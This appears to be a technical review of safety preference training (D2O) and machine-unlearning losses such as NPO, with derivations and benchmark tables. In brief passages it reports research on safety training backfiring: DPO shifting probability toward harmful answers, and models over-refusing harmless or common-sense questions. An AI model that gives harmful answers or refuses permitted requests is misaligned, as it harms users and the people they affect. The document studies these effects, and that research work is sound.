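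But the loss depends only on the gap. If the anchors fall to −30 and the dispreferred answer to −80, the margin is again 5 and the loss is close to 0, although the anchors have lost almost all their original probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents a failure of this kind in DPO. Two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were trained on pairs of their own answers to unsafe prompts, with refusals ranked above other replies. Training could shift probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. D2O also uses the model's own answers as the preferred ones. Using many varied anchors may make such a shift less likely, but the loss does not prevent it.

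### Where the anchors come from

The main model in the experiments, Alpaca-7B, often gives harmful answers to harmful questions, so its ordinary answers would make poor anchors. Duan and colleagues therefore put a moral instruction before each question while sampling. They adapted eleven such instructions from Constitutional AI, an earlier method that trains a model with feedback based on written principles. Most tell the model to avoid harmful, illegal, racist or sexist content. Others ask for an answer suitable for children, or one in the tone of a caring friend or therapist. This gave $K=11$ anchors for each of the 14,016 training prompts, or 154,176 in total. The instructions do not appear in the prompts during training or testing.

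Nearly all the anchors come from the original model, although the paper describes them as samples from different stages of training. Resampling starts only after 200 steps and then happens at steps that are powers of two. Each time, two new answers replace old ones for each dispreferred answer in the batch. One pass through 14,016 prompts in batches of 32 takes 438 steps, so resampling happens once, at step 256, if steps are counted from the start of training, or eight times if the count restarts after the first 200.

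What the anchors do to the model depends on the distribution $q$ from which they come. Averaged over many samples, the gradient that raises their probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$$

so following it moves the model toward $q$. If $q$ is the current model, the divergence is already at its minimum of 0 and the pushes cancel out. Anchors from the original model pull the trained model back toward its starting point, including its harmful habits. Anchors that the original model wrote under a moral instruction pull it toward the instructed behaviour, even though the instruction is no longer in the prompt.

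### Does the theory favour averaging?

Duan and colleagues derive the loss from a preference model for whole distributions. They define a distribution's reward as the average reward of its answers. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that people prefer the trained model's answers $\pi$ to the dispreferred answers $\mu$. (The derivation leaves two constants inside the sigmoid that do not cancel, and the loss omits them.)

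Their Theorem 1 states that, for $\alpha=\beta$, this probability is an upper bound on the one in DPO, which compares individual answers. If $M$ is the margin between a random answer from $\pi$ and a random one from $\mu$, the claim is

$$\sigma(\mathbb{E}[M])\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\sigma(M)]$$

This claim is false in general. It would follow from Jensen's inequality if the sigmoid were concave, meaning that its slope never increased, but the sigmoid is concave only for positive arguments. If the margins are −4 and 0 with equal probability, for example, the left side is $\sigma(-2)\approx0.12$ and the right side is about 0.26. Duan and colleagues mentioned this limit in the first version of the paper, in a different step of the proof. Margins start at 0 and successful training makes them positive, so the inequality may hold for most of a good run.

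A similar inequality does hold for the loss. The second derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $-\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, which is negative everywhere, so

$$-\log\sigma(\mathbb{E}[M])\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(M)]$$

With the same two margins, the left side is 2.13 and the right side is 2.36. The inequality means that, for the same answers and constants, the D2O loss is never higher than the average DPO loss. This does not make D2O a better loss to minimise, because reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the quantity it bounds will fall. D2O later beat DPO on the same data, and Duan and colleagues took this as support for the theorem, but an inequality between two formulas cannot be used to predict which trained model will be safer.

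According to the theorem, the loss also implicitly penalises the Jeffreys divergence, which is $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})+\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$. These penalties come from the objectives used in the derivation, but the loss itself behaves differently. When the anchors come from the reference model, raising their average log-ratio lowers $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$. When they come from the current model, the average log-ratio estimates $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the loss falls as that divergence rises.

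A better argument for averaging is its effect on the weights. Suppose that $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, the dispreferred answer's log-ratio is still 0, and two anchors have log-ratios of 20 and −20. DPO on separate pairs gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so it puts most of the weight on raising the probability of the anchor that has become less likely. If that anchor happens to be a harmful sample, DPO mostly reinforces a harmful answer. D2O gives both anchors a weight of one half, which limits the influence of a bad sample but also does less to restore a good anchor that is losing probability.

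### Results on Alpaca-7B

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that can already follow instructions, on the 14,016 prompts and tested it on 1,582 others. One reward model scored the harmfulness of the answers and another their helpfulness. The scores have no natural unit. Both reward models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, where they agree with human labels in 70 and 74 percent of cases. GPT-4, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared each answer with the original Alpaca's. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons in which the trained model's answer was judged better.

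| Method | Answers used in training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Alpaca | None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.6 |
| Gradient ascent | Dispreferred | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1 | 38.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Human-preferred | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Anchors | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7 | 27.0 |
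| DPO | 14,016 human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 297,394 human pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2 | 37.8 |
| D2O | Dispreferred and anchors | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 | 38.7 |

D2O was less harmful than DPO trained on the full dataset, which has about 21 times as many labelled pairs, and it won 61.82 percent of its comparisons with Alpaca, against 40.20 percent for DPO. Ties can be common, so a model with a win rate below 50 percent may still have won more often than it lost. One weaker variant of D2O won 21.81 percent of its comparisons but did at least as well as Alpaca in 80.22 percent, so it tied about 58 percent and lost about 20 percent.

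Two baselines are less informative than they look. The gradient ascent run barely changed the model's harmfulness and MMLU scores, although Duan and colleagues describe it as catastrophic unlearning. They had balanced the ascent with training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and plain gradient ascent has no such safeguard. Fine-tuning on the anchors reduced MMLU accuracy to 27.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. But it used 100 times D2O's learning rate and three passes instead of one, which may explain much of the drop.

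The model trained with D2O kept its general knowledge but became less helpful. Duan and colleagues call the drop in helpfulness non-negligible, and it was similar to the drop under DPO. SimPO showed the opposite pattern, with a helpfulness score of −2.98 and a harmfulness score of only −0.57.

For 200 test prompts, two college students also ranked answers from the original Alpaca model, DPO trained on the full dataset, and D2O, without knowing which model had written them. They judged D2O's answers the most harmless and about as helpful as DPO's. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study is small, but it doesn't depend on reward models trained on the same dataset.

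One example in the paper is a question about how to bug a roommate's laptop to find blackmail material. Alpaca recommended malware and a hidden camera. The DPO model began with a disclaimer that it did not advocate illegal activities, then named a monitoring program. The D2O model refused and pointed out that the roommate might lose trust in the user.

### Results on smaller models

D2O also outperformed the alternatives on Qwen2-1.5B. It lowered the model's harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81, while DPO on the human pairs lowered it only to 4.30 and ordinary fine-tuning on the anchors lowered it to −0.71. D2O also slightly lowered helpfulness, from −1.18 to −1.47.

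Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had already been trained with DPO and started at a harmfulness of −14.93. D2O lowered this only to −15.13, while fine-tuning on the anchors lowered it to −15.50. The fine-tuned model also scored better than D2O on helpfulness, two general reward models and win rate, and its MMLU accuracy was only 0.4 points lower. For a model that was already fairly safe, contrasting the anchors with dispreferred answers seems to have added little or nothing.

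### What each part contributes

Duan and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method on Alpaca-7B.

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 |
| No resampling during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.8 |
| A separate sigmoid for each anchor | −3.39 | −13.39 | 58.7 |
| DPO on the same anchors and dispreferred answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4 |
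| No anchors | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3 |
| Anchors sampled without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8 |

Anchors sampled without the moral instructions were worse than no anchors. Harmfulness was 1.09, close to Alpaca's 1.36 before training, so removing the instructions eliminated about 95 percent of D2O's improvement. This fits the gradient formula for the anchors, since ordinary samples from Alpaca pull the model back toward Alpaca while the other half of the loss pushes it away.

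Without anchors, the loss has the same form as NPO, apart from a constant factor. Duan and colleagues predicted that this version would make the model useless, but it did about as well as DPO trained on the 14,016 human pairs. DPO scored −1.02 on harmfulness, −13.39 on helpfulness and 32.4 percent on win rate. The result supports their view that the human-preferred answers contributed little, but it weakens their case against the loss without anchors. They give no MMLU score for the model trained without anchors, so it may still have lost general knowledge.

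Starting with an unbounded loss did lasting damage. In another run, Duan and colleagues used plain gradient ascent for the first 200 steps and only then added the positive terms and resampling. The model ended with a harmfulness of −0.54 and a win rate of 32.2 percent, far behind full D2O.

It is less clear how much averaging helps. With $\alpha=\beta$, giving each anchor a separate sigmoid produces exactly the DPO loss on the same pairs. Yet the reported scores for these two runs differ by 0.42 in harmfulness and 1.51 in helpfulness, presumably because of training details such as resampling or the number of passes. D2O beat the separate-sigmoid version by 0.88 on harmfulness, with similar helpfulness. Compared with the DPO run, it was better by 1.30 on harmfulness but worse by 1.29 on helpfulness. There may also be a copying error, because the separate-sigmoid scores for harmfulness, helpfulness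 and general reward match those printed for a run that kept updating both reference models.

Updating only $\pi_{r^+}$, the reference for the dispreferred answer, gave a harmfulness of −3.90 and a helpfulness of −12.43. Using the second reference model can therefore trade some safety for helpfulness, but it requires holding a third model in memory.

The constants had larger effects than some of these changes. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 lowered harmfulness to −6.22, while setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.15 raised it to −2.25. Duan and colleagues kept both at 0.1, which scored best on a general reward model. The number of anchors mattered mainly for helpfulness. With one anchor, the model was already less harmful than with DPO on the 14,016 human pairs, but its helpfulness was poor. Both scores were best with nine anchors.

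### Is D2O a negative-only method?

Duan and colleagues say that the dispreferred answers are the only human supervision signal in training. They changed "without Human Positive Samples" in the first version's title to "with Human Negative Samples" in the published version. Their description is accurate about the labels, since nobody judges or ranks the anchors, and in that sense D2O is a negative-only loss. But in both versions they also call the anchors "positive instances", and the loss treats them that way.

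The moral instructions are also human input. They describe good behaviour in eleven sentences, which the model uses to generate 154,176 examples of it. D2O's results are therefore evidence that a few written instructions can replace thousands of human-preferred answers, if the model can follow them. They are much weaker evidence that dispreferred answers are enough on their own. Cheng cites D2O as a method that "trains effectively using only dispreferred samples", but only the run without anchors fits this description, and it achieved about 40 percent of the full method's reduction in harmfulness. Duan and colleagues list the dependence on instructions as a limitation because it makes the quality of the anchors depend on the model's ability.

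They also tested the effect of better positive answers by having Phi-3-mini correct its own samples and using GPT-4o to check the quality of the results. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness fell only from −15.13 to −15.35, so for this model the quality of the positive answers mattered much more for helpfulness than for safety.

Much of D2O's reduction in harmfulness on Alpaca-7B still depended on the dispreferred answers. Fine-tuning on the anchors alone reached a harmfulness of −1.44, compared with −4.27 for D2O. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a different method, which adds a DPO term to ordinary fine-tuning to steer a model away from misaligned answers. Fine-tuning alone, without negative examples, failed to steer the model.

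Later work also supports using instructions to generate the preferred answers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model produced under a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), using each as the preferred answers in safety training with DPO. The model assigned low probability to the human refusals, and training toward them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The self-generated refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without those side effects. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models on their own refusals and harmless reasoning, and argues that such data preserve a model's abilities better than answers from a stronger teacher model. However, it warns that any safety training can lead a model to refuse harmless requests.

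## What do the reference model, retain data and self-generated answers each contribute?

D2O stabilises training by using the model's own answers as anchors. NPO uses a frozen reference model and, in most experiments, a retain loss. Suppose a model should forget that an invented author was born in Lisbon. In NPO, the reference model determines how strongly training keeps lowering the probability of "Lisbon" once it has begun to fall. It doesn't affect which city replaces Lisbon or how the model answers other questions. A retain loss on questions about other authors preserves those answers but doesn't supply a new birthplace. An anchor supplies one by raising the probability of a different reply to the same question.

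| Stabiliser | What it controls | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model inside the loss | When the push on a dispreferred answer fades | The old model's probabilities for the dispreferred answers | Replacement answers, and all other prompts |
| Retain loss | Behaviour on chosen data | Text that represents what the model should keep | Replacement answers, and anything unlike the retain set |
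| Anchors | Which answers gain probability on the prompts with bad answers | A model that can answer those prompts acceptably | All other prompts |

Training on one set of prompts can change the model's answers to others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" also tended to give that reply to common-sense questions. Anchor answers could spread to other prompts in the same way, so they may need a retain loss as well.

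Anchors also suit safety training better than knowledge removal. The old model's ordinary answers about an author it should forget contain the facts that training is meant to remove, so using them as anchors would teach those facts again. Avoiding this would take an instruction that keeps the facts out of the answers, as D2O's moral instructions keep out harmful content.

### Two kinds of retain loss

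Most unlearning experiments add one of two terms to the forget loss, multiplied by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \mathcal{K}_{\text{RT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Both terms are averages over the retain set. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}$ trains the model on the retained answers with the ordinary prediction loss, cross-entropy. $\mathcal{K}_{\text{RT}}$ keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the old model. In practice, it is computed one token at a time along the retain text.

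The cross-entropy and KL terms differ most where the old model was unsure. Suppose it gave three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the retain text contains the one with 0.3. The cross-entropy gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 0.7 at the first step and raises the logit. The KL gradient is zero until the model moves away from its old probabilities. If the model has memorised the retain set, as TOFU's starting model nearly has, the cross-entropy gradient is also small, so the two terms differ little.

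The two terms also have different targets. A model retrained on the retain set minimises cross-entropy on that set, so the cross-entropy term doesn't pull training away from the retrained model. The KL term's target is the old model, which learned from the forget set, so this term can preserve traces of the forget set in the answers to retained questions. But the retain set doesn't need to include correct answers for the KL term, because the old model provides the target probabilities.

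The direction of the divergence also matters. Suppose the old model gives two good answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.499 and gibberish 0.001, while the new model gives each good answer 0.25 and gibberish 0.5. The usual KL term, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is then 2.76, while the reverse divergence is only 0.69. Cross-entropy on samples from the old model would equal the reverse divergence plus a constant. The usual term therefore penalizes gibberish more, but it penalizes a model less for dropping one of its two good answers.

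Zhang and colleagues tried NPO with each term on TOFU's 10 percent task. Only the cross-entropy version kept most of the model's utility while reaching a forget quality above 0.05.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of the KL term in their Harry Potter experiment. The original model scored 40.0 on questions about the books and 60.5 on MMLU.

| Forget loss | Harry Potter score, no retain term | Harry Potter score, with KL | MMLU, no retain term | MMLU, with KL |
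|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 38.3 | 24.9 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 25.2 | 33.6 | 54.8 | 59.5 |
| WGA | 2.1 | 13.3 | 50.4 | 59.5 |

For NPO, the KL term recovered 4.7 of the 5.7 points lost on MMLU but undid more than half of the forgetting. With gradient ascent, it prevented the collapse but also almost all of the forgetting. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since CALIBURN with the same term scored 0.0 on the books and 59.5 on MMLU.

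### How much weight should the retain loss have?

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the cross-entropy term from 0 to 5 on TOFU's 10 percent task, with NPO as the forget loss. Model utility rose throughout. To their surprise, forget quality also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, then fell from 2 to 5. AdamW is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, so these changes come from the balance between the two terms, not larger steps.

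One conjecture is that the retain loss preserves answer templates and sentence structure while NPO removes the specific facts. Together, these effects bring the unlearned model closer to a retrained one, which also gives fluent wrong answers. The later fall may mean that the NPO term had become too weak relative to the retain loss.

The conjecture also explains why a retain term can raise forget quality on TOFU and yet weaken forgetting in the Harry Potter experiment. Forget quality is higher when the model behaves more like a retrained one, while the Harry Potter score only measures how well the model still answers. TOFU is a favourable case because its retained answers come from the same generator as the forgotten ones and share their format. A retain set of encyclopedia articles might protect general knowledge without teaching the model how to give a plausible wrong answer about an author.

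Larger forget sets needed more weight on retention. When Zhang and colleagues removed 20 or 30 percent of the authors with equal weights on the forget and retain losses, only NPO plus the retain loss passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. At 50 percent, its forget quality was only about 0.001. They then raised the retain weight to 5 for the 50 percent task and to 12 for a 90 percent task. Both runs reached a forget quality above 0.05 and a utility above 0.55.

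The weights may be larger partly because training is longer. Ten passes through 90 percent of TOFU take nine times as many updates as ten passes through 10 percent, which gives the damage more time to accumulate. The 90 percent result is impressive, but Zhang and colleagues computed forget quality only on a random sample of at most 300 questions from the standard 10 percent task, so that they could use the altered answers the benchmark already provides. They also tuned the weights, and tuning for forget quality requires a retrained model for comparison.

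### Moderate drift on the forget set

Zhang and colleagues also tracked how far the model moved from its old behaviour on the forget set itself:

$$\text{forget KL}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Some earlier methods maximised a divergence of this kind, on the theory that a model should behave very differently once it has forgotten something. On TOFU, the forget KL exploded under gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss. Under NPO, it grew slowly and levelled off at a moderate value, and the NPO-trained models gave fluent but incorrect replies.

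Their artificial data showed the same pattern, with the best trade-offs between forgetting and retention at a moderately large forget KL. Gradient ascent went far past this range after about 1,200 steps, while training on coin-flip labels changed the model too little.

This makes sense if the goal is to match a retrained model, which differs from the old model by some finite amount. But a moderate forget KL isn't enough to decide when to stop training, because the right value depends on how much the forget set had changed the model, and finding that out would require retraining.

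### When the two gradients conflict

A small forgetting step raises the retain loss if the gradients of the two losses have negative cosine similarity. In *BLUR*, Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity for NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss on MUSE News. It was negative for most of training at retain weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The combined step also kept switching between favouring the forget loss and the retain loss.

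A short calculation suggests why. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity, and let $\rho$ be the length of the forget gradient divided by that of the weighted retain gradient. When $c$ is negative, a small step along the sum of the two lowers both losses only if

$$|c|\;<\;\rho\;<\;\frac{1}{|c|}$$

At $c=-0.5$, both losses fall while $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 2. As NPO suppresses the answers, its gradient weights shrink, and so does $\rho$. Once $\rho$ drops below 0.5, the combined step makes the forgotten answers more likely again, which raises their weights. A forget loss whose weights shrink in this way can therefore reach a balance with a retain loss. Gradient ascent lacks this mechanism because its weights don't shrink.

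Adjusting the weights on the forget and retain losses can't remove all the conflict between them. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits each gradient matrix into perpendicular components, called singular directions. Along any component where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly, a small step that improves one loss must worsen the other. The conflict also varies between tokens, so Yüce and colleagues try to penalise only tokens the model can suppress without doing worse on the retain set.

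Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, remove the conflicting part of each forgetting step. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the forget and retain gradients, they replace $g_f$ with

$$\tilde g_f=g_f+\frac{\max(-\langle g_f,g_r\rangle,\,0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

The correction changes the step only when the gradients conflict. The new step is then perpendicular to $g_r$, so to a first approximation it leaves the retain loss unchanged. A single batch gives a noisy estimate of $g_r$, so Wang and colleagues use a running average over recent batches. On TOFU, the correction improved both forget quality and utility for gradient ascent and for NPO.

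### Separate memories for the optimizer

Adam and AdamW compute each update from running averages of past gradients and of their squares, called the optimizer state. If training alternates between forgetting and retaining steps that share this state, each retaining step influences the next forgetting step, and vice versa.

Two separate states prevent this mixing, but they also discard whatever the objectives have in common. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, found that this can be a real loss. In their tests on TOFU with other forget losses, the similarity between the gradients fluctuated widely and was not always negative. Their optimizer keeps a shared base state $B$ and a separate correction for each objective. For forgetting, the updates are

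$$\Delta_f\leftarrow\mu\Delta_f+(1-\mu)(g_f-B),\qquad B\leftarrow\mu B+(1-\mu)g_f$$

where $\mu$ sets how slowly the averages change. The parameters move along $B+\Delta_f$, and retaining steps work the same way with $g_r$ and $\Delta_r$. (A small correction for the zero starting values is left out here.) If the two gradients agree on average, both corrections shrink to 0 and the method acts like a shared optimizer. If they cancel, the base shrinks to 0 and it acts like two separate ones.

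Zhong and colleagues tested this with NPO and a retain loss on TOFU's 10 percent task, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5.

| Updates | Forgetting score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses in every step | 73.7 | 27.8 |
| Alternating, shared state | 67.8 | 49.2 |
| Alternating, separate states | 67.3 | 48.7 |
| DualOptim+ | 69.1 | 49.7 |

Nearly all of the gain in utility came from alternating between forgetting and retaining steps, and DualOptim+ added about half a point. The alternating runs took five retaining steps for every forgetting step, so less forgetting may explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it. In a related test that trained models to answer "I don't know", cutting the forget weight to a tenth in the joint runs raised utility only from 36.9 to 42.8, while alternating runs reached about 48.

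The forgetting score should be read with caution because it increases with any difference from the forgotten answer. For example, a reply that repeated "fullL" scored 94.9 out of 100. DualOptim+ also triples the memory needed for the optimizer state, although storing the state in 8-bit numbers reduces it to less than ordinary Adam uses.

### Priorities and limits instead of weights

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue against using a weighted sum of the forget and retain losses, because a legal duty to delete something shouldn't be traded against general ability. They instead propose a bi-level problem, which is to find the model with the lowest retain loss among all those that minimise the forget loss. Each update follows the forget gradient and adds only the part of the retain gradient perpendicular to it. This reverses the priority in *GRU*, which protects the retain loss from the forgetting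 step. On MUSE News, they report 19 percent better forgetting and 11.7 percent better utility than the strongest earlier methods.

Their toy example doesn't support the case against weighted sums, though. The retain loss is $(\theta-2)^2$, and the forget loss is $|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|$, which is at its minimum everywhere from −1 to 1. The bi-level solution is $\theta=1$. The weighted sum has the same solution whenever the weight on the forget loss is 1 or more, because only the retain loss varies inside the interval. They write, incorrectly, that a very large weight would allow any value in that interval.

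NPO poses a more serious problem for this formulation. Its loss reaches its minimum only when the answer's probability is 0, which a softmax never produces. No model minimises the forget loss, so there are no minimisers to choose among, and giving forgetting priority means lowering the answer's probability for as long as training lasts.

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, use a forget loss with a floor that the model can reach. At each position of the forget text they measure the entropy $H(p)$ of the next-token distribution, which is highest when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, and charge the model

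$$\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. Once the model is uncertain enough, the gradient is exactly 0.

They also reverse the order of the bi-level problem. They first take several quick steps on the retain loss, then one slower forgetting step under a limit on the retain loss. If the retain loss exceeds the limit, the penalty on it rises quickly and later declines slowly. They reason that the inner loop runs several steps at a time, so forgetting there would do several steps of damage before any repair.

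Reisizadeh and colleagues had found that putting retention first worked worse on their data. But on MUSE Books, BLADE had a combined score of 0.818, against 0.742 for BLUR with NPO. This comparison can't show which order is better, because BLADE also uses a different forget loss and trains only small adapters.

The TOFU score reported for BLADE depends more on how strongly a model suppresses the true answers than on how closely it resembles a retrained model. On the 1 percent task, BLADE scored at least 0.80 and the retrained model scored 0.655. The retrained model scored lower because it still gave the true answers some probability and its answers shared some of their wording.

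*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) sets a hard limit on the retain loss and adjusts the penalty during training. Its guarantee requires the retain and forget losses to be convex in the model's output probabilities. NPO's loss is concave in the answer's probability for $\beta\le1$, so the guarantee would not cover NPO at the usual settings. *SAUL* (2026) instead puts an explicit constraint on forgetting, because a limit on the retain loss alone doesn't determine when forgetting is sufficient.

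### When retain data are narrow or missing

A corrected gradient or a limit on the retain loss protects only what the retain set represents. Wang and colleagues point out that TOFU's retain set covers only other invented authors, whereas the aim is to preserve ability in all subjects, including the sciences and humanities.

Zhong and colleagues ran a more realistic test, without access to the original training data. They made Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people, using the model's own answers about them as the forget set. The retain set covered 20 similar people, and they measured utility on 20 others. Instead of NPO, they used forget losses that trained the model either to answer "I don't know" or to be highly uncertain.

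Utility on the people outside the retain set fell from 61.5 to between 25 and 49, depending on the loss and optimizer. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 50.9 percent to between 8 and 38 percent. MMLU accuracy stayed within two points of its original 64.6 percent, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of this damage. Zhong and colleagues did not repeat the test with a broader retain set, so it is unclear how much of the damage one would have prevented.

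Some methods need less retain data or none. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses retain data once, before training, to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions on that data are to each parameter. Training then makes smaller changes to the sensitive parameters. This saves computation, but the estimates describe the original model and may become less accurate as training changes it.

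Wang and colleagues also developed a version of their method that uses only the forget set. For each forget example, they fine-tune the model on that example and record how the parameters change. Subtracting this change should make the model forget the example. Before subtracting the change, they correct it to minimize harm to the model's performance on the other forget examples, which stand in for retain data. These examples can play that role, even though the model should forget them too, because they share grammar and format with text worth keeping and because the final update averages the corrected changes for all the forget examples.

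On TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama 2 7B, the original model's utility was 0.63. Without retain data, it fell to 0.00 under gradient ascent, 0.29 under NPO and 0.47 under this method. None of the three methods reached a forget quality of 0.05.

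## How well do these losses remove chosen knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test of NPO on TOFU with Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. They first trained it on all 200 invented authors for five passes over the data, then gave each unlearning method ten passes over the forget set. With batches of 32 questions, this came to about 13 updates on the 1 percent task, 63 on the 5 percent task and 125 on the 10 percent task. They ran every method with five random seeds and averaged the results.

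NPO was tested, with and without a retain loss, against gradient ascent, KTO and two methods that teach the model to answer "I don't know". The first trains the model directly to give this reply to forget-set questions. The second is DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the true answer as the dispreferred one.

On the 1 percent task, NPO and some of the older methods passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, though NPO scored higher. On the 5 percent task, only the NPO-based methods passed. On the 10 percent task, only NPO with a retain loss both passed and kept most of the model's utility.

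Zhang and colleagues published these results as plots. Qin and colleagues later repeated much of the comparison, also with five seeds, and reported the numerical values. The original model's utility was 0.62.

| Method | 1%: forget quality | 1%: utility | 5%: forget quality | 5%: utility | 10%: forget quality | 10%: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
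| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| DPO, retain loss | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

NPO alone was enough to remove knowledge of two authors. With ten or twenty authors, it still passed the forgetting test but lost most of the model's utility, so it also needed the retain loss.

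Both papers report each method's results at the pass where its forget quality peaked. This makes unstable methods look better than they would in practice, because finding the peak requires a retrained model for comparison. The choice matters less for NPO. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, NPO's forget quality levelled off after several passes and stayed there, while gradient ascent's fell steeply after its peak.

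### Fluent mistakes, gibberish and "I don't know"

With NPO and a retain loss, the model answered questions about forgotten authors in normal sentences of the right form, but got the facts wrong. Gradient ascent produced repeated words. Models trained towards "I don't know" gave that reply too often, even to common-sense questions, which probably explains DPO's very low utility in the table. Zhang and colleagues consider such replies tolerable if the only aim is to block unwanted content, but the replies don't match those of a retrained model, which would invent a plausible answer.

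A model trained with NPO can give fluent but wrong answers about authors in the retain set, the data it is meant to keep. When Qin and colleagues asked one such model for the name of a crime writer from Santiago, who was in the retain set, it answered Alejandro Escobedo instead of Jaime Vasquez. The model also kept some of what it was trained to forget. It correctly answered that another author preferred to write in English, but then invented a second language for her. Qin and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate NPO's faults, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

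### Where NPO ranks in later comparisons

Most later results for NPO come from papers that propose a rival method. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) provide a more neutral comparison in *OpenUnlearning*, although two of them had helped develop one of the competing methods. They ran eight methods on TOFU's 10 percent task with Llama 3.2 1B and tried 27 settings for most of them. For NPO, these were all combinations of three learning rates, three retain weights and three values of $\beta$ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.5).

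They scored each model on three qualities:

- *forgetting*, from four measures of how much the model still knows about the forgotten authors;
- *privacy*, from four membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a text was in the training data, with the highest score for a model on which the attacks do as well as they do on the retrained model;
- *utility*, from TOFU's model utility and a check for gibberish, relative to the original model.

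The table shows the harmonic mean of all three scores, then that of forgetting and utility alone. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Mean of all three | Mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
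| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO, "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

With privacy included, SimNPO came first and gradient ascent last. Without it, gradient ascent came first and NPO moved well ahead of SimNPO. The second ranking has an obvious flaw, because most of the methods beat the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal. (Its 0.47 follows from the formula. The published table gives 0.58, apparently carried over from the other mean.)

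NPO's poor privacy score comes from forgetting too much. Its forgetting score was 0.52, against 0.31 for a model that had never seen the authors, so the true answers had become suspiciously unlikely. The way the methods were tuned may have caused part of this. Someone removing data in practice has no retrained model to compare against, so Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, which favours settings that forget too much. SimNPO had less room to do so, since they tried it only at $\beta=3.5$ and $\beta=4.5$, where its gradient fades early.

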